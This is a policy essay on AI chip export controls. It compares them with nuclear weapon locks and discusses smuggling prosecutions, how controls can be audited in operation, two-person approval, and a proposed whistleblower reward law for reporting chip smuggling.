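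Prosecutors have continued to bring cases, including outside America. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents that allegedly covered up illegal exports of AI servers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting the technology site Ars Technica, reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

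The alleged motive in these cases is money. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said the Supermicro defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) compares chip smuggling to the spyware trade, where brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the business grow despite export controls. But the prosecutions probably exaggerate the role of sellers, because American police can arrest a reseller in Texas or Alabama much more easily than a buyer in China.

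### When the owner is the adversary

Launch crews who ignored a rule still worked for the government that had made it. They had passed background checks, were subject to military law, and gained nothing by firing a missile without orders. A chip's owner, however, may be the person the control is meant to stop. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owned a small California technology company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. If that is true, the new owner was a state with its own engineers and laboratories.

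| | Nuclear weapon with a lock | Exported AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Thousands | Millions |
| Who has custody | The government's own forces, unless someone steals the weapon | The buyer, from delivery onwards |
| Usual motive for circumvention | Keeping the weapon ready to fire | Profit, or computing power that the rules forbid |
| Time alone with the device | None, if the two-man rule holds; for a thief, until a recovery force arrives | Years |
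| Cost of one failure | Possibly a city | One more chip in the wrong hands, unless the same method works on every chip |

In 1962 Jerome Wiesner ranked protecting a weapon from an organised group that had seized it as the hardest aim for a lock. A smuggled chip is in the hands of such a group as soon as it arrives. If the owner ruined the chip while trying to defeat its protection, the mistake might cost $23,000, and the owner could buy another chip and try again. A thief who triggered the tamper response in a stolen bomb would not have a second bomb to work on.

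The owner may also control the connection between the chip and whoever is checking it. CSIS says critics worry that states such as China, which control their own network infrastructure, could interfere with location checks. It adds that large data-centre companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that fails to respond may simply be switched off.

Most chip owners are not smugglers, but an honest owner may still want to weaken the lock, for much the same reason as Strategic Air Command did. If a company earned $2 an hour from each of 10,000 chips, a faulty licensing service that stopped them all for a day would cost it $480,000. Its managers would want the chips to keep running whatever happened, and they might persuade the licence issuer to renew every licence automatically. Automatic renewal would have the same effect as a code of eight zeros, because the lock would still work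 but would never stop anyone.

One stolen nuclear weapon can kill hundreds of thousands of people. The 400 chips in the Florida case are less than 0.1 per cent of the number smuggled into China in two years, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. How much a small number of chips matters depends on what a government wants to prevent. The 100 hidden GPUs in Gloria Z's example could reach a draft treaty's strict limit in about four months, but they would need more than 300 years for a training run a thousand times larger. An export-control agency can therefore tolerate losses that would be disastrous in a nuclear arsenal, provided that smugglers and owners have to divert each chip or defeat its controls separately. The failure of Nvidia's mining limiter showed how quickly a successful method can spread to many owners. A chip maker's employee who leaked a signing key could do far more damage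 than a reseller who diverted a few hundred chips.

### Auditing a control in operation

The Minuteman episode is a reason to test controls in operation. An auditor could test operating licences by letting those on a few chips expire and checking whether the chips stop working. They could test location verification by switching on some stored servers and checking whether they respond.

A test like that would have exposed the alleged dummies in the Supermicro case, because a replica with no working chip has no secret key to sign with. Remote pings alone might not have exposed them, because the servers were supposedly in storage, which would have explained why they didn't respond. Switching on any one server would have been enough if all of them were replicas. If only one in five was, a random sample of ten would have had about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one replica.

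Strategic Air Command could order its own crews to take part in a test, but American officials need the cooperation of a foreign company, and often of its government, to enter a data centre abroad. CSIS recommends more inspections and more investigators, some of them posted to foreign governments. But an owner with notice of a visit can prepare for it. Prosecutors allege that Sun and others were preparing dummies the evening before the Commerce Department's inspection. Testing a licence also interrupts a paying customer's work, so an auditor could stop only a small sample of chips at a time.

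The auditors also have to be independent. If one of them really was staying with a buyer during the 2025 count, a more thorough method might not have helped.

### Adversary teams that test people as well as hardware

According to Stevens, Sandia had specialists in simulating adversaries from 1961 to 1981. Stevens's history also covers studies from 1984 and 1985 of deliberate unauthorised launch of the Army's nuclear weapons. Such studies presumably have to consider what a crew might do as well as how strong the lock is. The Army studies came more than twenty years after the first locks, but chip designers could test the people and the hardware together from the start.

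For chips, the most useful exercise might be a test purchase, in which an authorised team approaches a server maker with a doubtful order to see whether anyone refuses it. This would test the part of the system that allegedly failed in all three prosecutions, and it requires no new hardware. It might not work against a conspiracy that included senior managers, because someone would have to know about the test and might warn them.

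Sandia's teams had a large advantage over real attackers, who could not buy a nuclear weapon and take it apart. Anyone with enough money can buy an AI chip, so an official team might not find a flaw before a smuggler does. Kane's success suggests that a chip maker should use its own engineers as adversaries, but those engineers would also be best placed to sell a flaw or leak a key. The company would need to watch them more closely than it watches outside testers.

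### Splitting authority among people

The two-man rule and NATO's two routes for orders both required more than one person to agree before anyone could use a weapon. How much this helps depends on how independent those people are.

Suppose two people must approve each export, and each would wrongly approve 5 per cent of bad orders. If they judge independently, both will approve one bad order in 400. If the second person trusts the first in half the cases, both will approve about one in 38.

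Supermicro already had a compliance team separate from its sales staff. This separation had some effect, since the defendants allegedly produced false documents and dummy servers to get past the team. But it failed because the team relied on evidence from the people it was supposed to check. A second approver needs a separate source of information, such as customs records or a signed reply from the chip, and should not earn anything from the sale.

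The two-person rule is much less useful once the chips have been delivered. NATO's arrangement worked because the American custodian and the allied pilot answered to different governments. Everyone in a smuggler's data centre works for the smuggler, so requiring two employees to be present would give no protection. An outside government could supply the second person only if the owner agreed, perhaps under a treaty and at a small number of very large sites.

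### Protected reporting and the whistleblower bill

People who work with a control every day are often the first to know that it has failed. Stevens's history of Sandia mentions a provision for minority opinions in safety studies between 1960 and 1975, which presumably let members record their disagreement. It also mentions a 1989 internal review of how Sandia's staff raised nuclear safety concerns. There is little evidence that such channels led to better locks, and the official records attribute the Minuteman's new code to a need to save manpower.

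Congress is considering a stronger incentive to report chip smuggling. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, sponsored by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, would pay whistleblowers who report export violations to BIS, the export-control agency. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

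According to an article in Lawfare, a whistleblower would receive 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty, along with confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Under the House version as introduced, which PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* summarises, the information would have to be original and lead to a collected fine of more than $1 million. People who are not American citizens could qualify, and an employee who suffered retaliation could sue.

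The model is the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits the programme with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. IAPS expects the chip version to pay for itself, because the rewards would come out of the fines.

Rewards for informers suit chip smuggling better than they would have suited the missile force. A Minuteman officer who wanted to report a colleague for sleeping needed a safe way to do so more than a share of a fine. A large chip diversion is vulnerable to informers because it needs many helpers, including brokers, warehouse workers and shippers, and many of them take part for the money. If 30 people know about a scheme and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 79 per cent. If a reward doubled each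 person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 96 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another.

The reward depends on the government collecting a fine, which may be impossible if the violator is a foreign shell company with no assets. American protection against retaliation would do little for a warehouse worker in Malaysia and even less for an engineer in China. Large payments could attract many weak tips, and BIS has few people to read them. A whistleblower who expects a percentage of the fine might also wait for the scheme to grow before reporting it.

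A tip may also arrive too late to stop the shipments. In a case described by Lawfare, the research firm TechInsights alerted the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC to a violation involving chips TSMC had made. TSMC reported it to American authorities, but millions of the chips had already gone to China.
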